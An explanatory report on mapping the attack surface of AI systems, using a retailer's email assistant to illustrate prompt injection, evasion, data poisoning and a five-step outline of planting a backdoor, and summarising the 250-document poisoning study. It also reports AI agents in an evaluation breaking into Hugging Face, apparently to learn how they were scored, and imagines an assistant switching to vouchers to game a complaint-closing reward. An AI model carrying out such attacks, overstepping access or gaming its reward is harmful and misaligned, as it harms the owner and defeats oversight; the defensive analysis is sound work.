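# Threats and vulnerabilities in AI systems: how security assessments map the attack surface component by component

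## What threat, vulnerability, attack surface and risk mean

A security assessment is an organised search for the ways a system could come to harm and the places where a change would prevent it. Besides the trained model, an AI system includes the data the model learned from, the messages and documents it reads while it works, the programs it can call, the networks between them, the staff who run it and the rooms where the machines stand. An attacker may start at any of these and never touch the model directly. The assessor therefore goes through the system part by part, notes what somebody could do at each part and what would let them succeed, and combines the findings into a map.

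The quality of an attack surface map depends on distinguishing threats from vulnerabilities. A threat is what someone or something could do to the system, and a vulnerability is a weakness that would let it succeed. People confuse the two in both everyday speech and professional writing. Shirey (2007) complained in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (RFC 4949) that people frequently use "threat" when they mean a vulnerability.

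### The terms, on one example

Suppose a retailer runs a customer-service assistant built on a language model. The assistant reads every email sent to the support address, looks up the customer's order, searches a folder of help articles and writes a reply. It can also issue small refunds without human approval, which makes it an *AI agent*, a model connected to tools so that it can take actions as well as produce text. A stranger emails a complaint and adds an instruction below it to refund somebody else's order. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*, which means placing text where a language model will read it so that the model treats it as an instruction.

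| Term | Meaning | In the retailer's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Something the owner wants to protect, or needs for the system to do its job | Refund money, customers' addresses, the assistant's ability to answer at all |
| Threat | A potential action or event that could harm a system, together with whoever or whatever would cause it | A fraudster uses an email to obtain a refund on another person's order |
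| Threat actor | A person, group or automated system that could carry out a harmful action | The fraudster, or a program that sends such emails by the thousand |
| Vulnerability | A weakness in a system, its controls or its use that a threat could exploit | The refund tool never checks that the order belongs to the sender |
| Attack surface | All the points at which an attacker could put something into a system, take something out of it or influence it | The inbox, the attachments, the help folder, the administrators' login page, the outgoing replies |
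| Reach | Whether a given actor can get to a given point on the attack surface | Anyone can reach the inbox; only staff can reach the help folder |
| Exploit | The concrete means by which an actor uses a vulnerability | The email with the extra paragraph |
| Attack path | A sequence of exploited weaknesses, often in several parts of the system, that ends in harm | The model obeys the paragraph, and the refund tool then pays without a check |
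| Control | A measure that removes a weakness, blocks reach to it or limits the harm | A rule that refunds go only to the card that paid for the order |
| Risk | The likelihood that a threat exploits a vulnerability, together with the harm that would follow | How often such emails would succeed, and how much money would leave |

The attack surface is a list of places, and a place can be on the list without being vulnerable. The inbox is on it even if every check behind it works, because the assistant would be useless if nobody could write to it. Shirey's glossary has entries for *attack* and *attack tree* but not for *attack surface*, so the table gives a working definition.

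His definition of an asset covers more than money and records. A resource is an asset if the security policy requires its protection, if somebody intends a control to protect it, or if the system needs it for its mission. The help articles meet the last condition. They are public and have no value to a thief, but the assistant cannot answer a question about returns without them.

Shirey says vulnerabilities can arise in design, in implementation, or in operation and management, and the assistant could easily have all three kinds. In its design, the customer's words and the retailer's instructions may reach the model as a single text with no reliable marker separating them. Whether that is a fault in the model or in the system around it is disputed. In its implementation, a programmer may have forgotten to check the order against the sender. In its operation, former employees may still hold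 passwords that let them edit the help articles. A code review would probably catch the missing check, but it would not catch the passwords.

Shirey defines risk as an expectation of loss and ties it to one threat, one vulnerability and one harmful result at a time. "Fraudsters collect refunds on strangers' orders because the tool never checks ownership" is a risk in this sense, while "the assistant is risky" is not yet one. Shirey lists four ways to deal with a risk. The retailer can avoid it by removing the refund tool, shift it to an insurer, limit it by capping each day's refunds, or accept the loss and carry on.

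### Where the official wordings differ

The *threat* page in the online glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists 22 definitions of the term. Seventeen begin with the words "any circumstance or event", and most of those go on to mention a potential for adverse impact on an organisation, its assets or individuals.

ISO and IEC, which publish the international standards jointly, instead define a threat as a "potential cause" in ISO/IEC 27005, their guidance on managing risk, which is ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022). InterPARES Trust's *threat* entry records "a potential cause of an unwanted incident" and credits it to an older standard, ISO/IEC 13335. ISO/IEC 27000, the overview standard of the same family, is no longer a good place to find the definition, though many people would look there. The sixth edition,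 ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), replaced the 2018 edition in July 2026, and the two bodies stopped treating the standard as a terminology document. A consultancy that follows the series counts twelve remaining terms on ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27000* page and sends readers to ISO's online platform for the rest. Anyone citing "ISO 27000" for a definition now needs to give the edition.

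A threat defined as a cause could be the fraudster, while a threat defined as an event would be the fraudulent refund. An assessor who merges lists based on the two definitions may therefore count one danger twice. NIST uses *threat source* for the intent or situation behind the harm and *threat event* for the event itself. Shirey likewise separates the "threat agent" from the "threat action". He also reports that the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, describes a threat by its agent, its presumed method, the resource under attack and the vulnerabilities it would use, which makes the vulnerabilities part of the threat.

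The official definitions agree that accidents count as threats. Shirey lists human error, equipment failure and natural disaster as accidental threats. NIST's definition of a threat source includes a situation that may accidentally trigger a vulnerability. ISO/IEC 27005 divides the sources of risk into human, environmental and technical, and its human sources may be unintentional. Shirey also records, but does not recommend, a narrower usage that excludes accidents by defining a threat as the ability and intent of a hostile entity. He reserves the word "attack" for deliberate acts, so an employee who mistakenly pastes last year's refund policy into the help folder is a threat to the retailer but not an attacker. Listing that employee as a threat is useful because the mistake is possible only when nobody reviews changes to the folder, and an employee with a grudge would exploit the same weakness.

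The disagreement over likelihood is more harmful. One of NIST's 22 definitions of "threat" is the likelihood or frequency of a harmful event, and the same page lists "negative risk" as a synonym. ATIS's telecommunications glossary includes a similar definition, the likelihood of an attack on a computer system. Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, reproduces a European Commission definition that also equates threat with likelihood and expressly excludes impact. Under these definitions, "threat" is the likelihood half of risk. A team that writes "high threat" to mean "likely" and then adjusts the entry for likelihood has counted likelihood twice.

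Definitions of risk vary just as much. ISO and IEC define it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, an effect that can be positive, though a note adds that information security risks are usually negative and can arise when threats exploit vulnerabilities. One definition that NIST lists is the level of impact, given what a threat could do and how likely it is. It doesn't mention vulnerabilities, so someone who relied on it alone could list risks without inspecting the system for weaknesses.

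### Johnston's case for starting with the weaknesses

*Being Vulnerable to the Threat of Confusing Threats with Vulnerabilities* (Johnston, 2010) criticizes a similar habit. Roger Johnston was a member of the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Argonne National Laboratory, which works for the US Department of Energy. His paper is a five-page opinion piece in a journal of physical security. It was not peer reviewed and offers no data, so its argument depends entirely on its reasoning.

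Johnston defines a threat as a prediction about who might attack which assets, when, with what resources and goal, and how likely the attack is. He defines a vulnerability as a specific weakness or missing security measure that many different adversaries could exploit. In one of his examples, the threat is that thieves could break in and steal equipment, and the vulnerability is that the lock on the door is easy to pick. In another, the threat is that adversaries might install malicious software in the personnel department to steal identity numbers, and the vulnerability is that the computers there have out-of-date virus definitions. Threats and vulnerabilities do not match one to one. A thief, a spy and a vandal can all exploit the same weak lock, and a thief who finds a good lock can look for a window.

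He argues first that vulnerabilities are easier to assess than threats. Assessing threats is mostly speculation about people who are not present and may not exist, and whose motives and resources are complicated if they do. A vulnerability, such as a weak lock, can be tested directly. In his view, records of past incidents do not solve this problem, because they only allow reaction and they miss the rare catastrophe. He also claims that knowledge of vulnerabilities would be worth more even if both kinds of knowledge were equally easy to get. An organisation that makes a reasonable effort to fix its vulnerabilities is fairly well protected whoever attacks, while one that understands its attackers but neglects its vulnerabilities can still be attacked in many ways.

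He also gives a way to spot a threat assessment mislabeled as a vulnerability assessment. Such an assessment lists a few items, usually in a table with made-up rankings, and each would take a major project to fix. A real vulnerability assessment produces dozens or hundreds of very specific findings, many of them cheap to fix. An AI risk register whose rows read "data poisoning", "prompt injection" and "model theft" would count as a threat assessment by this test.

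Johnston distinguishes a vulnerability from a feature. Assessors often list a public road near a facility as a vulnerability, but he argues that the road is only an attribute of the site until somebody pairs it with an attack scenario, such as a truck bomb or an insider throwing goods over the fence to an accomplice's parked truck. These scenarios call for different countermeasures. Without a scenario, the only visible remedy is to remove the road, which may be expensive, impractical or far more than the problem needs. The distinction matters a lot for AI systems, where "the assistant reads email from strangers" describes a feature until somebody specifies how an attacker would exploit it.

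The road example also weakens the bolder half of Johnston's argument. Someone has to imagine the truck to recognise the road as a vulnerability, so the analysis already includes a potential attacker before any ranking begins. Johnston concedes that vulnerabilities would be irrelevant without threats, and that good risk management needs both threat and vulnerability assessments. Shirey uses the term "dangling vulnerability" for a weakness with no corresponding threat and therefore no implied risk.

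The main reply to Johnston is that if a proper assessment finds hundreds of weaknesses, the owner has to choose where to begin, and a bare list gives no reason to choose one over another. Shirey judges which weaknesses an owner can tolerate by considering attackers. A weakness may be tolerable if the attack is very difficult to carry out, and even an easily exploited one may be tolerable if the attacker would gain little. But if the attack is easy and well understood and the system has many users, somebody will probably try it. Suppose the retailer's assessor finds that the assistant will reveal the internal titles of help articles and that the refund tool skips the ownership check. Both are real weaknesses, but putting the refund tool first requires considering who would profit from each.

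Much of Johnston's argument still holds. Repairs as cheap as updating virus definitions don't need to be ranked. Ranking starts to matter when a repair is expensive, for example because the retailer would have to retrain the model. The amount of guesswork also varies by place. Anyone with an email account can reach the inbox, so it is fairly safe to assume that every sort of attacker will eventually try it. At the help folder, the likely attackers depend on which employees have access and what they might want, so his warning about speculation applies in full.

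### What the confusion costs

Suppose the retailer retrains its model every few months on questions and answers from its public customer forum, and an assessor writes "data poisoning" in the findings. *Data poisoning* means planting or altering training data so that the model learns behaviour the attacker wants, so the term names an action. A manager who reads the finding learns what an attacker might do, but not how to respond. The company might then buy a product simply because it is labelled as protection against poisoning.

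If the assessor had written "anyone can edit the training source unnoticed", the manager could work out the repair from that sentence. "Anyone can edit" points to permissions, and "unnoticed" points to the lack of a change log and of a review before retraining. The forum's openness, taken alone, is another of Johnston's roads. Closing the forum would fix the problem but destroy what made it useful. Keeping a dated copy and checking what has changed since the last one would sacrifice much less.

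The sentence about editing also applies to more than the attack that prompted it. A rival company or a bored teenager could use the same weakness, and a well-meaning customer who posts a wrong answer would do similar damage by accident. Repairing the forum does not eliminate data poisoning, because an employee with access to the stored training files could still carry it out. A register with the single line "data poisoning: mitigated" omits this remaining threat.

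Removing an attacker is also different from removing a weakness. A reader's comment on *Threats vs. Vulnerabilities*, a short blog post (Schneier, 2011), illustrates this with a gunman. Shooting the gunman first eliminates that threat but leaves the survivor just as vulnerable to bullets. Wearing a bulletproof vest reduces the vulnerability without changing how many people want to shoot. Similarly, if the retailer bans the forum account that planted a false answer, it removes that attacker but leaves the weakness in place.

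### Five components and two boundaries

To find weaknesses at this level of detail, an assessor needs a set of places to look. This report divides the system into five *components*. This is a working division, not a published standard, and other schemes divide the system differently.

- Data is everything the system learns from, reads or stores, from forum posts and incoming emails to help articles and customer records.
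- Software is the code that runs, including the model itself, the refund tool and the libraries that outsiders wrote.
- Communications are the channels that carry data between the parts of the system and to and from the outside world.
- People are all those who build, run, supervise or use the system, whether or not the retailer employs them.
- The physical environment is the premises and surroundings in which the machines and the people work, with their doors, power and cooling.

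Assessors need to agree in advance that content belongs to data and the channel that carries it belongs to communications. The fraudster's paragraph is a data problem because encrypting the connection would not stop it from reaching the assistant intact. A mail server that accepts a forged sender address is a communications problem, even when the message is harmless. If a planted instruction arrives under a forged address, the assessor records two weaknesses, because two different repairs would help.

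The word "environment" can also blur the line between software and physical weaknesses. Programmers use it for the operating system, settings and installed libraries that a program runs with, all of which count as software. The physical environment means buildings, rooms, equipment and what surrounds them. A wrong setting that lets the assistant read files it should not see is a software weakness, though engineers may well say that "the environment" is misconfigured. If a visitor can walk into the server room and leave with a disk, the weakness is physical, even if only data is lost.

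## Who might attack, and what they can do

To judge which weaknesses in the retailer's five components somebody could use, the assessor has to describe the possible attackers. The four main properties to describe are the attacker's goal, access to the system, knowledge of how it works, and resources. Unlike "a hacker", the description "a customer who wants somebody else's refund, can send email, has read the public help pages and has a free evening" specifies all four, so the assessor can compare that person with each weakness. A former employee with the same goal and resources needs a separate entry because he may still have a password for the help folder and will remember how staff approve refunds.

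### Goal, access and knowledge

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) provides a vocabulary for the first three properties, sorting attackers' goals by the kind of damage involved. An *availability breakdown* stops other people from getting timely and reliable service. An *integrity violation* makes the system produce the outputs the attacker wants. A *privacy compromise* leaks information about the training data or the model itself. For generative systems, such as the retailer's assistant, the report adds *misuse*, where the attacker gets round the developer's protections against harmful uses. The fraudulent refund is an integrity violation, and a stranger who gets the assistant to reveal customers' addresses has compromised privacy.

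What this report calls access appears in the NIST taxonomy as capabilities, of which there are six:

- Training data control lets the attacker insert or modify some of the examples the model learns from.
- Model control lets the attacker change the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output.
- Testing data control lets the attacker alter the inputs that the finished model receives.
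- Source code control lets the attacker modify the learning algorithm or a library it uses.
- Query access lets the attacker send inputs to the model and see what comes back.
- Label limit is really a restriction. It describes an attacker who can plant training examples but cannot choose the labels, the "right answers" attached to them.

An attacker's knowledge of the system ranges from *white-box*, where the attacker knows everything about it, to *black-box*, where the attacker knows little or nothing and uses the same interface as any customer. *Gray-box* attackers fall in between. For instance, they may know the model's architecture but not its parameters. White-box attackers are rare, but researchers study them to learn how well a system withstands the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical.

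Assessors should be cautious about treating an attacker's limited knowledge of a model as protection. A black-box attacker can train a substitute model, use full knowledge of the substitute to develop an attack, and then try that attack on the target. Such attacks often transfer, apparently because different models learn overlapping decision boundaries.

### One goal, different kinds of access

Suppose the retailer puts a classifier in front of the assistant to mark each incoming email as genuine or suspicious, and an employee reads the suspicious ones. The fraudster wants his email marked genuine. He has several ways to cause that error, and they require very different access.

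| Method | What he must change during training | What he must change at use |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Nothing | His own email, reworded until the classifier passes it |
| Targeted poisoning | Some training examples, chosen to make the model err on particular emails | Nothing |
| Backdoor poisoning | Some training examples, which he marks with a pattern | His own email, which must carry the same pattern |
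| Model poisoning | The model's parameters | Nothing, or the pattern if he has planted a backdoor |

The reworded email in the first row is an *adversarial example*, an input altered, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the research literature that require control of both training data and test data. They add that an attacker can plant a backdoor through the source code, particularly when the owner outsources the training.

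Anyone with an email account can attempt evasion. Who can attempt poisoning depends on how the retailer trains the classifier. If it retrains on messages that customers forward as suspicious, any customer can contribute training examples. If it trains only on a closed archive, poisoning would require an insider or a supplier. Reviewing the archive would not prevent evasion, so the retailer would have to address the two attacks separately. Limiting emails per sender would slow evasion, though perhaps not by much. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries, and a fraudster can open more than one email account.

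### ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' actions

The NIST taxonomy describes what an attacker wants and needs. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of what attackers do. It follows the design of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* defines a *tactic* as the attacker's objective at one stage of an attack and a *technique* as a method of achieving it. For example, persistence (keeping a foothold) is a tactic, and poisoning a dataset is one technique for achieving it. ATLAS takes 14 of its tactics from ATT&CK and adds AI Model Access, for gaining some level of access to the model, and AI Attack Staging, for preparations such as training a substitute model.

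Real attacks combine several techniques. In 2020 Microsoft's red team, staff who attack their own company's systems to test them, targeted an internal model that approved requests for cloud resources. They started with only query access, but learned enough from the model's responses to build a working copy. They then found inputs that the copy handled wrongly and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused.

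Version 2026.05 of ATLAS, from May 2026, contains 16 tactics and 101 techniques, according to MITRE (2026). CyberDefenders counts about 170 techniques, including sub-techniques, and 57 case studies. In September 2025, MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. Much of this growth reflects more people writing entries, so it doesn't measure how fast attacks are multiplying. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) credit a project with 16 companies for more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies. ATLAS now has monthly releases, so any citation of its size should include the version.

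The evidence in the catalogue is also uneven. CyberDefenders describes the case studies as real attacks on real systems, but the Microsoft exercise was a test by the system's owner. Vassilev and colleagues mention several ATLAS cases of evasion against malware detectors and an email filter, and note that researchers carried them out and no attacks in the wild resulted. ATLAS now grades its techniques by maturity, meaning how strong the evidence is that anyone uses them. A technique graded "feasible" has worked in a research or academic setting. An assessor with little time could reasonably leave those techniques until last.

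A technique is something an attacker does, so one technique can exploit several different weaknesses. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written for the security consultancy NCC Group, describes two examples of data poisoning. One attacker writes to a badly protected storage folder that holds the training files, and another misuses the rating buttons of a chatbot that learns from its users' feedback. The owner can fix the folder's loose permissions in an afternoon, but fixing the chatbot means changing how the product works, because it is designed to learn from strangers.

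For this reason, the claim "we have covered ATLAS" is as weak as the entry "data poisoning: mitigated" in a risk register. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) separates techniques from weaknesses by sorting published sources into three groups, covering vulnerabilities, incidents and adversaries. It puts ATLAS in the last group.

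The ATLAS catalogue is more useful for finding steps that many attacks share. MITRE (2026) used it to map attack patterns against OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and identify "chokepoint" techniques that adversaries rely on. Blocking a step that many attack paths need protects a system more than blocking one that attackers can easily avoid.

### Resources

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, produced a scale for estimating how much money, skill and patience to expect from an attacker, which neither the NIST taxonomy nor a list of techniques covers. The scale appears in a report on protecting the weights of the most advanced AI models. (Weights are the parameters described above, and a thief who copies them can run the model without restrictions.) It has five *operational capacity* categories, OC1 to OC5, and each includes all the capacities of those below it. OC3 covers a mix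 of attackers that includes hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists. OC5 covers highly resourced state operations whose dedicated teams tailor their research to a single target. RAND describes the categories as thresholds along a continuum, and acknowledges that a single scale simplifies differences in attackers' funding, expertise, staff, infrastructure and existing access.

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry, AI companies and elsewhere. It listed 38 ways to steal weights and scored how feasible each was for each category of attacker, from 1 to 5. Each score estimates the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with only commonplace defences. The chance that at least one operation succeeds is higher when many groups try. Eight of the 38 methods were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5.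 RAND then defined five security levels, each providing the protection needed against the category with the same number.

RAND says the scores summarise the experts' opinions. The experts agreed fairly well about the less capable attackers and ordinary digital intrusion, but disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5, and about physical break-ins, bribery and compromised suppliers. They broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

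RAND also warns against the common shortcut of estimating an attacker's prospects from the price of an attack. A state that already has a suitable software flaw and the staff to exploit it pays only the small extra cost of using them again, even if the flaw sells for $500,000 on the market. An assessor who goes by the market price may wrongly conclude that few people would spend that much on the target.

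The scores date from 2024 and cover only theft of weights. RAND left out training data poisoning, as well as prompt injection that does not lead to running code, so the retailer could use the categories but not the scores. The gap in ability between the lower categories of attacker may also have narrowed since then. Krawczyk and colleagues say that easily available AI tools may let even non-technical people carry out complex attacks. If they are right, an assessor can no longer safely rule out a skilled attack because the likely attacker is an amateur.

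### The attackers in research papers and the attackers in practice

Much of what researchers know about attacks on AI comes from experiments in which they decide how much access the attacker has. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked whether those assumptions match the systems that companies run. They set out what an attacker has to know and be able to change for each of the six most studied attacks: poisoning, backdoors, evasion, copying a model through queries, and two that infer facts about the training data. They then gave 271 people who worked with AI in industry an anonymous 43-question survey, which covered topics such as who could access the training data, the model and its inputs.

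All six attacks were relevant in practice, but research papers tended to be "too generous" to the attacker. Companies generally either allowed outsiders to query the model and see its outputs, or gave them no access at all. Papers on poisoning and backdoors assumed the attacker could alter an unrealistically large share of the training data, and papers on black-box evasion and model copying assumed the attacker could make too many queries. Grosse and colleagues give the example of a company where an attacker can access 1% of the training data, which is less than most academic attacks require. They do not conclude that such a company is safe, because some attacks need to alter only a little data.

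The survey has limits that matter for an assessor today. The team recruited volunteers through personal contacts, social media and online communities. Participants reported on their own companies' access rules and may have been wrong about them. The questions about access concerned employees, clients and outsiders with permission to use something, so the answers would not cover an intruder who breaks in, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that real attack surfaces may be larger. The team also excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. Little in that sample resembles the retailer's assistant, which reads email from any stranger and can pay out money, and for systems like it the generous assumption that anyone can supply inputs is correct.

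Evidence from real attacks supports the survey. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that collect passwords). The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had used the mathematical optimisation common in the academic literature. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, some by people who wore masks or held up pictures of somebody else. US prosecutors say that a New Jersey man later used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

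In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), Smith and Ingram of the US Sandia National Laboratories argue that ordinary intrusion is often a more practical way to attack an AI component than a mathematical attack, if the attacker can get into the surrounding system. They cite more than 100 malicious models found in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The files contained hidden code, which an attacker can plant without understanding how the model reasons. Smith and Ingram also claim that attackers' goals are shifting from controlling the network to controlling the AI's output, for instance to flood its operators with false alarms. They give examples of this shift but no counts, so it is more a reasonable expectation than a measured trend.

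Counts of attacks exist, but they are hard to use. Krawczyk and colleagues cite an analysis of 500 recorded attacks in which 53.6% targeted the model, 35.2% the data and 11.2% the deployment. The analysis attributes its dataset to ATLAS, but ATLAS has only 57 case studies, so it is unclear what the 500 attacks are. Krawczyk and colleagues also caution that many attacks go unreported. An assessor should not use these percentages to divide up a budget.

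### When the AI system is the source of the threat

nccdavid proposes that designers treat the language model itself as a potential threat actor, in addition to the people who use or deceive it. These models take in text that attackers control, their output is partly random, and nobody can rely on them to enforce their own restrictions. Anyone who can steer the model can therefore use whatever it has access to. nccdavid advises designers to deny the model any access they would not give an attacker, and to check its output as they would any untrusted input.

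The retailer's assistant can currently look up every order. Under nccdavid's rule, it could look up only the logged-in customer's orders, and a separate program would decide whether a refund is due. The fraudster's paragraph might still fool the model, but the model couldn't look up another customer's order.

One objection to the rule is that it makes models less useful. An assistant that compares records across many customers, for example to spot fraud, needs access that no customer should have. nccdavid allows such a model to be placed deeper in the system, with severe restrictions on what can reach it, but admits that this creates other problems. The rule also seems too blunt if it treats every model alike, including one that reads only text written by the company's own staff. nccdavid would apply it to "any model at all" because the field is immature, but emphasizes models that handle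 untrusted data. The strict version is easy to defend for the retailer's assistant, which reads strangers' emails all day.

The proposal mostly concerns a model that an outsider has steered, but a model can also cause harm with no outsider involved. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation* of August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

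A threat does not need intent, since general definitions of the term include accidents. The NIST taxonomy is narrower because it covers attacks. It defines availability and integrity attacks as "deliberate interference" and leaves out flaws that cause failures without an adversary. That boundary is sensible for a book of attacks but too narrow for a list of threats. It would also stall an assessment, because the assessor would have to settle whether an agent really intends anything before listing it.

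Intent helps to predict how a threat will respond to defences. A fraudster who is blocked will look for another way in, unlike a flood, so a defender has to expect him at the weakest point. An assessor can test whether the source of a threat adapts to obstacles, and an agent pursuing a task may well adapt. Suppose the retailer rewards its assistant for closing complaints quickly. The assistant might learn that paying a refund closes a complaint, and if somebody caps refunds, it might start issuing vouchers. The assessor should plan for it much as for a persistent person, even though it has no intent to harm the retailer.

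The four properties still describe such a system. Its goal is the task it has been given, together with whatever its training rewarded. Its access is its tools and passwords, its knowledge includes everything it has read, and its resources are the computing power and the number of copies that the owner runs. The owner cannot be sure of the goal but decides which tools the system has and how many copies run. Taking away the assistant's power to issue vouchers would stop it from handing them out, whether the idea came from a fraudster or from the way the retailer measures success. Filtering strangers' emails would not stop it in the second case.

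## Vulnerabilities in data

The retailer wrote very little of the text that shapes its assistant. A supplier trained the underlying model on pages from the public web, customers write the forum posts used in each retraining, employees write the help articles, and strangers write the emails. An attacker who can't break into the retailer's computers can still add text to several of these sources. To identify those sources, the assessor follows the data in the order the system takes it in.

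### Six stages, from collection to use

| Stage | Typical weakness | Who can reach it | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of web pages, posts or old emails | Nobody knows who wrote an item or whether it has changed | Anyone who can publish on a source | Records of origin, dated copies |
| Labelling, which attaches the right answers | Nobody compares one labeller's answers with another's | Staff, contractors, customers who report emails as suspicious | A second labeller on a random sample |
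| Training on the stored files | Files can change between the check and the training run | Anyone with write access to the storage | A fingerprint of each file, compared just before the run |
| Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set for a particular job | The examples come from outsiders and nobody reviews them | Forum members, companies that sell examples | Review, limits per contributor |
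| Retrieval, in which a program finds stored documents and adds them to the model's input | Outsiders' documents and internal ones share one index | Anyone who can edit a document or send one that gets indexed | Separate indexes, tighter editing rights |
| Use, when the model reads an email, web page or image | Untrusted text joins the owner's instructions | Often anyone at all | Fewer privileges while the model reads it |

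A fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file. Security staff can use it to detect tampering after the first check, but not problems already in the file when it arrived, such as a false answer that a customer posted on the forum before the retailer took its copy.

The first four weaknesses affect what the model learns, and the last two affect what it reads while it works. The last two are much easier to recover from, because deleting a bad help article takes effect at the next search, while undoing a poisoned training run may mean finding a clean copy of the data and training again.

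At the labelling stage, an attacker can change the labels on emails without altering the emails themselves. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on models that handle both images and text, calls this label flipping and says it degrades a model's overall performance. In the retailer's case, a group of customers could report genuine emails as suspicious until the classifier began to hold up genuine complaints.

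The retailer cannot fix every vulnerability in the table. Its supplier collected the web pages, probably years ago, and the retailer cannot inspect them. It can ask the supplier for records, buy from another supplier, or assume that the model may contain something harmful and restrict what the assistant can do.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

A backdoor is more selective than a flipped label, because only the planted pattern, or *trigger*, sets it off. The attack goes roughly like this:

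1. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as an odd phrase, and the behaviour that should follow it.
2. The attacker writes documents in which that behaviour follows the trigger, and publishes them where the developer collects data.
3. The developer gathers these documents with everything else. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that it predicts the next piece of text better, and since the attacker's text always follows the trigger, the parameters come to link the two.
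4. The developer tests the finished model with inputs that do not contain the trigger, and sees nothing wrong.
5. After release, the attacker supplies the trigger, or an ordinary user does so by accident.

The attacker acts in the first, second and last steps. The vulnerabilities are in the other two, where the developer accepts documents of unknown origin and then relies on tests that could not expose the problem.

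### The 250-document study

Until recently, most researchers who studied this attack on large language models assumed that the attacker controlled a certain percentage of the training data. That was reassuring, because an attacker would need an enormous amount of poisoned data to make up a fixed percentage of an enormous collection. In October 2025, a team from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, reported experiments that contradict the assumption (Souly, Rando et al., 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the data at random. Some of the smaller models also trained on half or double the usual amount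 of clean text. The team ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

The poisoned documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish when the trigger appeared and write normally otherwise. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random *tokens*, the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. To measure whether the attack worked, the team gave the finished models 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and compared the output's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly damaged.

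The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made hardly any difference.

The team used about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, a common rule for efficient training. Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. For comparison, the last column below shows how many such documents an attacker would need to fill 0.1% of the data, a share that earlier research had assumed.

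| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

In the experiment, the attacker needed 250 documents for each of the four models. Measuring the threat as a percentage of the training data would make the 13-billion-parameter model look safest, because an attacker would need more than 150,000 documents to reach 0.1%. An automatic check based on a fixed percentage also becomes weaker as the training data grows. For example, a rule might flag any contributor who supplies more than 0.001% of the training text. For the smallest model, that limit is 120,000 tokens, or about 71 of these documents, so the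 rule would catch an attacker who planted 250. For the largest model, the limit is 2.6 million tokens, and the same attacker could plant 1,500 documents without being flagged.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs may stay constant because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it teaches the model almost nothing that would contradict the poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues instead cite evidence that larger models learn from fewer examples, which might offset any dilution, and both explanations could be true.

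Two further sets of experiments showed the same pattern. In one, the trigger made an existing model switch from English to German. In the other, the team fine-tuned two chat models so that the trigger made them comply with harmful requests. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. The fine-tuning experiments are closer to the retailer's situation, because it retrains on a public forum where a determined person could post a few hundred answers.

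### How far the finding reaches

Producing gibberish is a nuisance, and the team chose it partly because it is easy to measure. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the German experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Anthropic says in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code. It also says that the attacker's main difficulty has always been getting chosen text into the training set rather than producing enough documents, since somebody who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could always make the page longer.

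An attacker may have only modest difficulty getting malicious text into web data, and would have almost none with the retailer's forum. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one widely used training set.

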